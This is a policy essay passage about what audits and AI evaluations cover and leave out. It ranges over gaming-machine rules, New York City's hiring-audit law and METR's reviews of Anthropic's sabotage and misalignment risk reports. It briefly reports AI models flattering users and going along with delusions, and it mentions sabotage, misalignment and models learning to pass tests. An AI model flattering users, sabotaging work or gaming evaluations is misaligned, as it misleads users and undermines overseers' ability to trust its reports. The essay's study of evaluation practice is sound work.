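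Lawmakers can make it harder for designers to substitute one harmful feature for another by limiting players' losses directly. A cap on how much a player may lose in a day would cover spin speed, stake size, payback and any feature developers invent later. But it would also restrict people who can afford their losses, and players could get around it by opening accounts with several operators. A ban on a single feature is easier to accept, though designers can get around it more easily. A ban on celebrating losses is still worthwhile if it ends that practice, even if designers then try something else.

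### Rules that arrive years later

The Commission consulted on its slot rules in July 2020 and introduced them 15 months later. It took over three more years to extend similar rules to other casino games. The stake limit took 21 months from the start of the consultation. A company could redesign a chatbot many times in that time.

GLI's draft acknowledges that it will lag behind new technology. It tells readers not to assume that a technology is forbidden because the standard doesn't mention it, and says that nobody can write requirements for every bonus feature developers may invent.

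Regulators could reverse that default and require approval before a company releases a new feature, as Nevada does for new machines. For AI products, this would delay many harmless changes along with the harmful ones. Regulators could act with less delay by combining a general prohibition with specific examples and adding to them as new designs appear. GLI's fairness clause already does this by banning designs that mislead players about their chances and including near misses in an explicitly non-exhaustive list of examples. The regulator can act against a new misleading design under the general prohibition, and companies can still test for the listed ones.

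### Products without a fixed set of features

A regulator can write a rule about a slot game's spin button or winning tune. This is harder with a general-purpose chatbot, which may act as a tutor and later as a romantic partner even though its developers never built a "companion" feature.

California's law deals with this by looking at what a system can do, so a company can't avoid the law simply by calling its product an assistant. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) also highlights this focus on capabilities. As Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd explain in *New safety rules for AI companion chatbots*, the law covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining relationships across several conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for certain tasks. But many general chatbots can keep a lonely person company, so it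 may be unclear which of them the law covers.

Some parts of a general-purpose product are still as fixed as the spin button on a gaming machine. The company decides whether to send notifications to people who have stopped using it, whether to reward them for returning every day, and how hard it is to cancel. Lawmakers can regulate these choices without defining what counts as a companion.

A rule for the conversation itself has to cover how the chatbot behaves. GLI's clause against encouraging people to continue after they want to stop would be easy to adapt to chatbots. A tester could say goodbye in 1,000 varied conversations and count how often the chatbot urged the user to stay. Lawmakers would have to define urging and set a limit on how often it can happen, but the rule would apply to any chatbot, whatever its developers built it for.

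## Who sets the scope of an AI evaluation, and what is left out?

An AI evaluation may or may not count how often a chatbot urges its users to stay, depending on who sets the scope. In Nevada, the manufacturer of a gaming machine pays for the tests, but the state approves them. AI evaluation has no single equivalent arrangement. Sometimes a law specifies what the auditor must measure. More often, the developer and the evaluator negotiate what the evaluation covers, and the developer decides how much access the evaluator gets, how long it lasts, and what the evaluator may publish.

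### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, shows how legal wording fixes an audit's scope. The law covers certain automated tools for screening job applicants or choosing whom to promote. Since July 2023, employers have needed a recent bias audit for any tool it covers, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify the people the tool assesses. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analyzed every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months.

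For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates what share of each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two the tool selects. A group's impact ratio is this selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 60 of 200 white applicants and 21 of 100 Black applicants, the rates are 30% and 21%, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7, or even 0.2, has complied with it, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

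Many tools give each applicant a score instead. The auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, the middle score in the sample. This is easy to calculate, but employers rarely hire everyone in the top half. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate, but the audit doesn't show this disparity.

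The law does not require an auditor to check whether the tool picks people who do the job well. It also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. Its race and sex categories come from a form that employers file with the federal government, so an existing record helped to set the scope. In a study cited by Gerchick and colleagues, Groves and other researchers examined the public comments on the city's rules and found that industry lobbying had also influenced the definition of a covered tool and the omission of those other characteristics.

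#### Choosing the data

Within these limits, auditors and employers have a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the audit reports were based on records of real applicants, 16% were based on test data, and 9% were unclear about which was used. One auditor used randomly generated scores for imaginary applicants. With enough applicants, random scores give every group a ratio close to 1, however the real tool behaves. The law also lets an employer rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so the audit on an employer's website may include few or none of that employer's applicants.

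Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the true rate for women would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.53. If the tool had selected those 50 women, the ratio would be 1.2.

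Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure would be 28%.

The audits did disclose information that an applicant or a civil rights lawyer could not have gotten from most employers before the law. Fifty-three percent of them reported at least one ratio below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex.

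#### Who complies

The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, so an employer can also decide that its recruiters don't rely on the software enough for the law to apply. Outsiders then can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, from about 2% of the Fortune 500 and some other organizations. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

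The city did little to find the rest. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the agency handled complaints.

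Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample and would probably gain customers from stricter enforcement. But stricter enforcement would mostly produce more reports of the same kinds of ratios.

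Auditors have also adjusted their services to the law. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe how their firm, Eticas, turned its broader method for auditing bias into software that meets the law's specific requirements. They discuss the law's limitations openly, but a client who only needs to comply has little reason to pay for the broader audit.

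### Audits that the developer commissions

Two sellers of hiring software commissioned audits before any law required them to. HireVue sells recorded video interviews and automated assessments. In 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm, to examine its ready-made assessments for people starting their careers. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, objected in 2021 that the report left out the products that had drawn the most criticism, including those that analyzed applicants' faces. HireVue announced around the same time that it was dropping facial analysis. This change makes the omission more reasonable for future applicants, but not for those the software had already scored.

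The other company, pymetrics, sold computer games that measured applicants' traits and compared them with those of an employer's successful staff. It funded researchers at Northeastern University to audit its screening software and let them examine the source code. They checked whether the software met the company's fairness commitments, above all whether it tested its models against the four-fifths rule, and found that it did. They did not test whether people who did well in the games also did well in the job. The audit paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), has eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics.

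Access to the source code did not broaden the pymetrics audit, because the researchers were looking for evidence that the company had kept a promise it had already made. Checking such a promise is a sensible starting point, since a company should be able to prove what it tells customers. But companies choose their promises and are likely to choose ones they expect to keep.

Audits under Local Law 144 also covered HireVue's tools. Gerchick and colleagues concluded that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same analyses, which DCI had carried out. Sharing an analysis saves money, and the law allows it. But someone applying to JetBlue can't tell from such a report how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants.

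#### Who pays

HireVue and pymetrics both paid for their own audits. Such payments can bias auditors, even unconsciously. Brundage and colleagues warn that approval can become a formality when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, and they say this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, a regulator-run fund, and an industry levy. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate audits. However, they care about harms that lead to claims, and a lonely person who spends every evening with a chatbot may never file one. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and don't recommend a particular one.

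Who pays for an audit may matter less than whether paying gives them influence over what is tested. Nevada's gaming machine manufacturers pay for testing but cannot choose the tests. An AI company that commissions an audit usually both pays for it and has a say in what question it addresses.

### Contracts, access and time

The companies that build the most capable models mostly give evaluators access voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues surveyed this work at the end of 2025 and found that developers and evaluators almost always negotiated confidential contracts covering scope, access and the right to publish. Outsiders could therefore seldom tell whether an evaluator had wanted to investigate something else.

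Most evaluators could only send questions to a model and read its answers. They rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Some faced severe limits on how many questions they could send, and others had results that became outdated when the developer updated the model during the test.

These conditions make some questions easier to study than others. In a week, an evaluator can ask a model 1,000 chemistry questions and score the answers. To learn whether people become dependent on a chatbot, the evaluator would need to follow users for months or see the company's records of their behavior. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators usually looked for harms that appear in a single use of a system, not in extended use.

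Evaluators with only a few days also tend to reuse existing tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily, and often unintentionally, examine "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". Vague company claims have a similar effect, because an auditor can check whether a filter blocks 99% of certain requests but not whether the company takes users' wellbeing seriously.

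The evaluators' expertise narrows the choice further. Apollo Research mainly tests whether models deceive people, and SecureBio studies biological risks. METR, a nonprofit, concentrates on the danger that people lose control of AI. In a progress report, METR (2025) described work on predicting which abilities could lead to this and measuring how well automated monitors catch misbehavior. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people evaluate the safety of frontier models full time. When developers shared non-public information, evaluators mostly used it to study deception and biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks.

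Access has improved since that survey. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic sensibly wants evaluators who are experts on frontier models and hold no shares in the company they assess, but none of the organizations it named specializes in how chatbots affect the people who talk to them.

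### What nine evaluations asked

METR discloses the terms of its work in unusual detail, and it conducted seven of the nine evaluations in the table below. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and its later review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. Another METR review (2026) covered Anthropic's account of the risks from AI that automates research and development (R&D), and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the next version.

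Two more dealt with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Later that year, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's own analysis. The last was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

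Brundage and colleagues mention the other two evaluations. In 2025, OpenAI asked outsiders to criticize its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. The same year, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models.

| Evaluation | Question | Access | Who chose the question | What lay outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | How the other company's models behave, including flattery in Anthropic's tests | The models, with some safeguards relaxed | Each company, for its own tests | The other company's governance; effects of long use |
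| Reviewers of gpt-oss, 2025 | Whether OpenAI had properly assessed the danger of people retraining the model | Drafts of the risk assessment | OpenAI | Effects on ordinary users |
| METR, October 2025 | Whether the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Unredacted report and other materials | Anthropic, through its claim | Harms other than sabotage |
| METR, March 2026 | The sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | Anthropic, through its report | Harms other than sabotage |
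| METR, February to March 2026 | Misalignment risk from agents inside four companies | The companies' most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning | METR | Effects of chatbots on the public |
| METR, May 2026 | Whether Anthropic's February report supports its conclusion on automated R&D | The report's argument and survey results | Anthropic, through its report | Other kinds of risk |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic's case on misalignment in high-stakes settings | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic, through its report | Anything the report did not cover |
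| METR, November 2026 | Anthropic's August case on automated R&D | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Anthropic, through its report | Other sections of the report |
| METR, November 2026 | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's R&D | Internal data and about 15 interviews | METR, within limits that Anthropic set | How Anthropic divides computing power between capability and safety; effects on users |

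One of the nine covered flattery. Anthropic ran simulated conversations with OpenAI's models and its own, and found that all except OpenAI's o3 flattered users to some degree. Some also went along with users' delusions. None of the nine evaluators set out to learn whether a product keeps people using it longer than they want or makes them emotionally dependent.

Most of the evaluations in this sample come from a group that studies loss of control, so the sample is not representative. Evaluators who need no special access can choose other questions. In 2025 the American nonprofit Common Sense Media tested companion chatbots, including Character.AI and Replika, and advised that nobody under 18 should use them. Its testers considered emotional dependence, but they could not see what the companies optimized the products for or how long real users stayed.

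### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic went much deeper than the evaluations Brundage and colleagues had surveyed. It ran from August 12 to October 29 and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's researchers studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

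Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This is credible because the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow progress down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, but argued that Congress should see the full version.

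The redactions left readers with the most easily measured part of the evidence. The main public figure comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. By that measure, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4 times as fast. METR's staff saw much more than these scores, but the public can check little else.

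METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders would have learned more about the company's priorities from the result than from another benchmark score.

#### Independence without a fee

Anthropic did not pay METR for this work. METR depends on donations, though developers give it access to their models and free tokens. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this falls far short of independence. Tokens are worth money, METR has only about 35 employees, and some of them have close social ties to staff at AI companies. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

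METR has acknowledged some of these problems. It noted in November that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that member's work.

Yet METR has publicly criticized Anthropic. In May 2026 METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D, partly because the survey behind that conclusion was weak evidence. In November METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's dependence is therefore easier to see in what it may examine and publish than in what it concludes.

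Published criticism is incomplete evidence, though. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. If a company did veto a review, outsiders might never learn it existed.

### Why so few evaluators study dependence

Public comments show that industry pressure helped narrow New York's hiring law. The evidence for frontier models is much weaker. Contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how often a developer has turned down a question about engagement.

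Developers do accept some scrutiny that could cost them money. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. A company that cared only about revenue would avoid evaluations of misalignment too. Still, a company may find it easier to discuss a future catastrophe that threatens the whole industry than evidence that its own best-selling product is hard to stop using.

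Difficulty of measurement only partly explains what evaluations leave out. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control, and that models may have just learned to do well on the tests. Evaluators study the problem anyway. Flattery is easier to test, since Anthropic could look for it in simulated conversations. If evaluators chose whatever was easiest to measure, they would test for flattery routinely and seldom study loss of control. Ease of measurement matters more after evaluators have chosen a topic, when it affects which tests they run and which results they can defend.

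A better explanation for evaluators' choice of topics is that they prioritize catastrophic risks. A few hundred people cannot study everything, and a mistake about biological weapons or loss of control might be irreversible, so METR can reasonably leave emotional dependence to others.

This doesn't justify the whole field's neglect of the subject. If a chatbot had 500 million users and one in a thousand became seriously dependent on it, that would be 500,000 people. Studying them wouldn't take researchers away from work on biological weapons, because the people best placed to do it are psychologists and addiction researchers. They would need records of how people use the product, which the developer controls.

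At a public hearing, Nevada's regulators had to defend their decision to allow near misses on gaming machines. No one has to give a similar explanation when an AI evaluation leaves out user dependence because the contract was narrow, the deadline was short and the evaluator was an expert in something else.

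## Does a narrow certificate lend legitimacy to what it did not test?

An AI evaluation that leaves out user dependence provides no evidence about it. This would do little harm if everyone still treated user dependence as untested. Critics of auditing argue that people instead become more willing to accept the rest of a product once one part has passed.

### The argument

The argument has four steps. People read a certificate as broader than it is. The company then uses it to answer critics and defend lawsuits. Regulators conclude that somebody has dealt with the problem. Journalists, researchers and officials who might have examined the rest of the product work on something else instead. Any of these steps can hold without the others; for instance, a judge may give weight to a certificate that no customer has seen.

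The accounting scholar Michael Power made an early version of the argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of audits through British companies and public services. He argued that audits produce comfort as well as information. An organization learns to keep the records that auditors check, and outsiders feel reassured even if the audit reveals little about the work itself.

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu raise a similar worry about AI in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. A company is audit-washing when it uses an inadequate audit to claim credit or compliance it has not earned. At worst, they write, a poor audit "even excuses harms that the audits claim to mitigate". They favor auditing AI, and they blame audit-washing on poor design and unclear standards rather than on narrow scope alone.

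*Fairness Audits as Theater*, a 2026 ICLR Blogposts essay, lists four things a company gains by hiring a reputable auditor: evidence of diligence if someone sues, a basis for calling the system fair, reassurance for its own staff, and less outside pressure to change. The essay concludes that better metrics will not solve the problem and that the people affected need the power to refuse a system. But it argues from examples and does not measure whether scrutiny falls after an audit.

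In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) say it is "actively harmful" to keep writing more audit standards that contradict one another and that companies ignore. They also warn that fixed standards go out of date. In less than a year, OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT and added image handling, so a standard written for the original product would no longer have been enough. They propose a permanent board that keeps revising the standards. A certificate can therefore be too narrow in time as well as in subject, and buyers may still feel reassured by a test of a version that nobody uses any more.

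### Do people read a certificate too broadly?

Medicines provide some direct evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug if its benefits outweigh its risks, so an approved drug may not work very well and may have serious side effects. When the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin surveyed nearly 3,000 American adults for a study published in 2011, 39% believed that the FDA approved only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed that it approved only drugs without serious side effects. A large minority therefore thought approval meant more than it did.

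Experiments on AI have found weaker effects. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing part of an inheritance through an online bank. One group had a software adviser with no further description. A second group read that a reliable agency had certified the software's processes as unbiased. A third read that a mathematical proof showed the software would take their preferences into account. The fourth had a certified human adviser.

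The certificate and the proof had almost no effect on trust, except on how well participants thought they understood the adviser. Trust changed substantially once participants learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed. The abstract also reports a higher median investment with the verified adviser, but its figures exceed the €10,000 that participants had available to invest, so they are best ignored.

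*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one experiment in which labels raised trust in AI and another in which they did not. Tausch and colleagues suggest the results differ because a label may help a product that people distrust but add nothing once their trust is high enough. If so, a certificate would raise trust in an unknown company much more than in a famous one.

The legitimation argument, however, also requires trust to spread from what was tested to what was not. The closest test of this is *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), in which 478 participants read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, then judged three scenarios and answered questions about the technology. The choice of word did not significantly change how people judged the scenarios, but "trustworthy" led them to expect the technology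 to be easier to use and more benevolent than "reliable" did. Ease of use has little to do with trustworthiness, so a favorable word about one quality did improve opinions of another. However, the participants saw guidelines rather than a certificate, and the study did not test either word against no label.

Unfavorable labels also have limited power. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) is a preregistered study, meaning the researchers fixed their plan before collecting data. It gave each of 2,610 people a flattering AI with either no label or one of three warnings. A plain notice that the system was AI made no detectable difference. A warning about flattery lowered trust in the AI's morals by 0.18 standard deviations, and a more severe warning about its effects lowered it by 0.16. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.18 means that a randomly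 chosen person who saw no label would be more trusting than a randomly chosen person who saw the flattery warning about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning did nothing.

The warnings had little effect on whether the AI's advice swayed people. The proposal to print a certificate's exclusions on it could have the same problem. A buyer may read that nobody tested the product for emotional dependence, think slightly less of the product, and still use it in the same way.

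None of these experiments settles the question, but a better one would be easy to run. Researchers could describe a companion chatbot to two groups and tell only one of them that an outside laboratory had certified its data privacy. They could then ask both groups how likely it was that the company had designed the chatbot to be hard to leave. If the group told about the certificate thought this was less likely, its members would be treating a privacy test as evidence about something it did not cover.

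### An approved machine in court

A certificate can affect a company's legal position regardless of what the public thinks of it. The most relevant ruling on a gaming machine is the Federal Court of Australia's *Guy v Crown Melbourne Limited (No 2)* (2018). Shonica Guy, who had gone bankrupt after years of gambling, sued the casino operator Crown Melbourne and the manufacturer Aristocrat over a machine called Dolphin Treasure.

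Dolphin Treasure shows five video reels that look alike, but in one version the first four have 30 stops each and the fifth has 44. The sunrise, a valuable symbol, appears once on each reel, so five sunrises land on a given line once in 35.64 million plays on average (30 × 30 × 30 × 30 × 44). If the fifth reel also had 30 stops, the average would be once in 24.3 million. The longer reel makes this result about 1.5 times less likely, a much smaller distortion than the factor of 16 in Wilson's sample game.

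Guy also objected to the uneven spread of other symbols over the reels, the wording of the payback information, and the celebration of losses as if they were wins. In one example before the court, a player bet 30 credits and got back 15, and the machine treated this as a win. Guy argued that these features misled players and that offering them to vulnerable people was unconscionable, which in law means that it seriously offended standards of fairness and good conscience.

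The court rejected every claim. It gave two reasons for rejecting the claim of unconscionable conduct under Australia's consumer statute. The first was that every feature had received "regulatory approval under a highly prescriptive scheme", which included an assessment of fairness. The judge applied this reasoning even to the long fifth reel and the uneven symbols, which no rule expressly covered. In the companies' defense, Aristocrat's witness had said that, as far as she knew, no regulator had ever raised either feature as a concern.

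This partly supports the idea that approval can protect a feature nobody specifically tested. The judge's other reason was that Guy had not identified real people whom the companies had exploited, so this claim would have failed even without the approval. The claim of misleading conduct failed on its own merits. The judge found that the machine did not represent its reels as equal, and that any confusion about the payback wording would disappear once a person started to play or read the available information. For the celebrated losses, the screen always showed both the bet and the amount won.

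The Federal Court of Australia also left open the largest question, whether regulatory approval would have excused the companies if the machine had misled players. Real estate agents and lawyers in Australia have lost consumer cases even though they too work under detailed regulation. The judge did not rule on near misses either, because Guy's lawyers first relied on them in their closing arguments.

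The approval in this case was also formally broad. Australia's national standard has a general ban on misleading displays, and the judge inferred that an approved machine had met that requirement. An approval that explicitly covered only random numbers and payback would have given the companies less to rely on. A promise to assess "fairness" with no test for particular features may therefore protect a company better than an explicitly narrow certificate. Nevada's statement that approval does not certify safety would also make this defense harder to use.

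### Liability protection in California

Lawmakers can also decide in advance what legal effect a certificate will have in court. California's SB 813 originally proposed doing this for AI. The state's attorney general would have authorized private organizations to certify AI models and applications. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that an early version created a rebuttable presumption that certified developers had taken reasonable care. In a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, the person suing would have had to produce enough evidence to overcome that presumption.

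Others described the protection as stronger. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called it civil immunity. The law firm Pillsbury called it an affirmative defense that would not cover intentional misconduct. The difference matters because an injured person can try to overcome a presumption but can do little against immunity.

A more serious problem was that the legal protection probably covered more than the tests did. A certifying organization had to explain how it would deal with certain severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and models that act on their own or escape control. But the summary of the bill describes a presumption of reasonable care that applied to injuries caused by a certified model in general. If a chatbot encouraged a user's dependence and the user came to harm, the family might have faced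 a presumption that the developer had earned mainly through tests for weapons and hacking.

Supporters of such protection can fairly argue that developers need some reward for volunteering for audits, but that doesn't justify extending the reward to risks the auditor never considered.

Legislators rewrote SB 813 before the governor signed it on September 9, 2026. CalMatters' summary of the final law mentions no presumption or immunity. Instead, a state agency must take steps by January 1, 2028, to select and regulate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary and says the law takes effect on January 1 (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). A developer may still try to use a favorable assessment as evidence of care, but a court would have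 to decide how much it proved.

### How companies use a favorable result

Companies do present narrow results as answers to wider criticism. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, give the example of Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software. Clearview claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. But many critics objected to how Clearview had obtained people's photographs, which no accuracy score could address. Despite its claim, Clearview still faced legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union.

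Raji and colleagues report that HireVue required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the results of the audit of its hiring software. Anyone who signed could find out what the auditor had left out but could not freely tell others.

After privacy violations, the US Federal Trade Commission often requires a company to obtain outside assessments of its privacy program. Goodman and Trehu recount that Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company during the same period. They note that such an assessment compares a company with its own goals rather than with an outside standard.

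An unfavorable audit can be useful to a company too. Facebook commissioned a review of its effect on civil rights in 2018. In their final report in 2020, the auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer described the findings as the start of a journey and promised to adopt only some of the proposals. Nobody could make the company act on the findings. The report also covered only the United States, while critics were raising serious concerns about Facebook's conduct elsewhere.

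### An implant and two factories

People arguing about failed certification often cite three disasters unrelated to AI. In each, an outside body had checked the manufacturer or the workplace, but the failures were of different kinds.

| Case | Outside check | What happened | Later rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP breast implants, France | TÜV Rheinland, a German company, approved PIP's quality system and made eight announced visits from 1998 to 2008 | In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had used industrial silicone instead of the approved gel | The EU's top court held in 2017 that certifiers have no general duty to test implants or make surprise visits; a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021 |
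| Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi | The Italian company RINA certified it under SA8000, a labor standard, in August 2012 | A fire killed more than 250 people that September | A German court dismissed a claim against the retailer KiK in 2019 because it came too late; a Karachi court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire |
| Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed clothing factories | Bureau Veritas, a French company, had audited working conditions at a factory there for the Canadian retailer Loblaw | The building collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people | Ontario courts rejected claims against Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in 2017 and 2018 |

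Rana Plaza is the clearest example of harm outside an audit's scope. Auditors who check pay, working hours and child labor do not calculate whether a building can carry its load. The narrow scope helped the auditor, Bureau Veritas, in court because it had never agreed to inspect the structure.

PIP fraudulently hid the industrial silicone in its implants from inspectors, who examined the company's procedures and documents but did not test the gel. The EU court added that a certifier who sees signs of a problem must take all necessary steps to investigate, so certifiers could rely on documents only until they had a reason to doubt them.

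Ali Enterprises does not fit the pattern, because SA8000 covers health and safety. Workers died behind barred windows and locked exits, which a fire safety inspector should look for. A wider scope would not have helped if the auditor failed to check for hazards it already covered.

False certificates may have more to do with auditors' incentives and access than with narrow scope. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomized trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central fund rather than by the companies they inspected. They also describe an analysis of audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand.

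### Do regulators stop looking?

It is harder to show that a certificate makes officials less vigilant, because nobody records the investigations they never began. One study cited by Raji and colleagues offers some evidence. It found that the compliance notices restaurants display did not reliably reflect how safe the food was, and that inspectors spent a disproportionate amount of time settling disputes about the notices' accuracy instead of dealing with hazards.

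In Nevada, approval replaced disclosure. Board member Hyte preferred to rely on the Board's approval instead of posting the odds on machines, although players could not learn the odds from that approval. But the regulators knew how clustering worked when they allowed it, so the certificate did not mislead them.

Official testing can also leave a serious gap for years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested facial recognition software but did not report how accuracy varied between demographic groups. In 2019 it examined these differences and found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The earlier tests may have made the software look better examined than it was. It is equally possible that even fewer people would have looked for problems without them, and we cannot tell which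 is true from this episode alone.

### Narrow audits that widened scrutiny

Raji and colleagues credit an outside audit with exposing the gap in NIST's tests, though it was also narrow. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three companies' software identified a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate reached about 35% for darker-skinned women but was below 1% for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru did not examine whether police should use facial recognition or where companies got their photographs. Raji and colleagues list voluntary moratoriums, lawsuits and redesigned products among the results of outside audits in general.

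This is strong evidence against the idea that a narrow audit must close off debate. However, unlike a certificate, *Gender Shades* reported a failure, and the companies had no control over what it tested or reported. People may wonder what else is wrong with a product when they read about one serious flaw, but they have less reason to ask when they read that it passed.

Narrow mandates can also prompt criticism of their limits. New York City's hiring law led to enough published audits for researchers to show how much the audits left out. The Center for Democracy and Technology now cites the law as an example of a mandate too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Without the law, reformers would have had less evidence of what such audits miss.

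Wider rules also followed the implant and factory disasters. In 2017 the EU adopted a regulation requiring certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. After Rana Plaza, clothing brands and unions signed a binding agreement under which engineers inspected factory buildings and published their findings. But the checks were widened only after people were injured or killed, so these reforms are little evidence in favor of the earlier audits.

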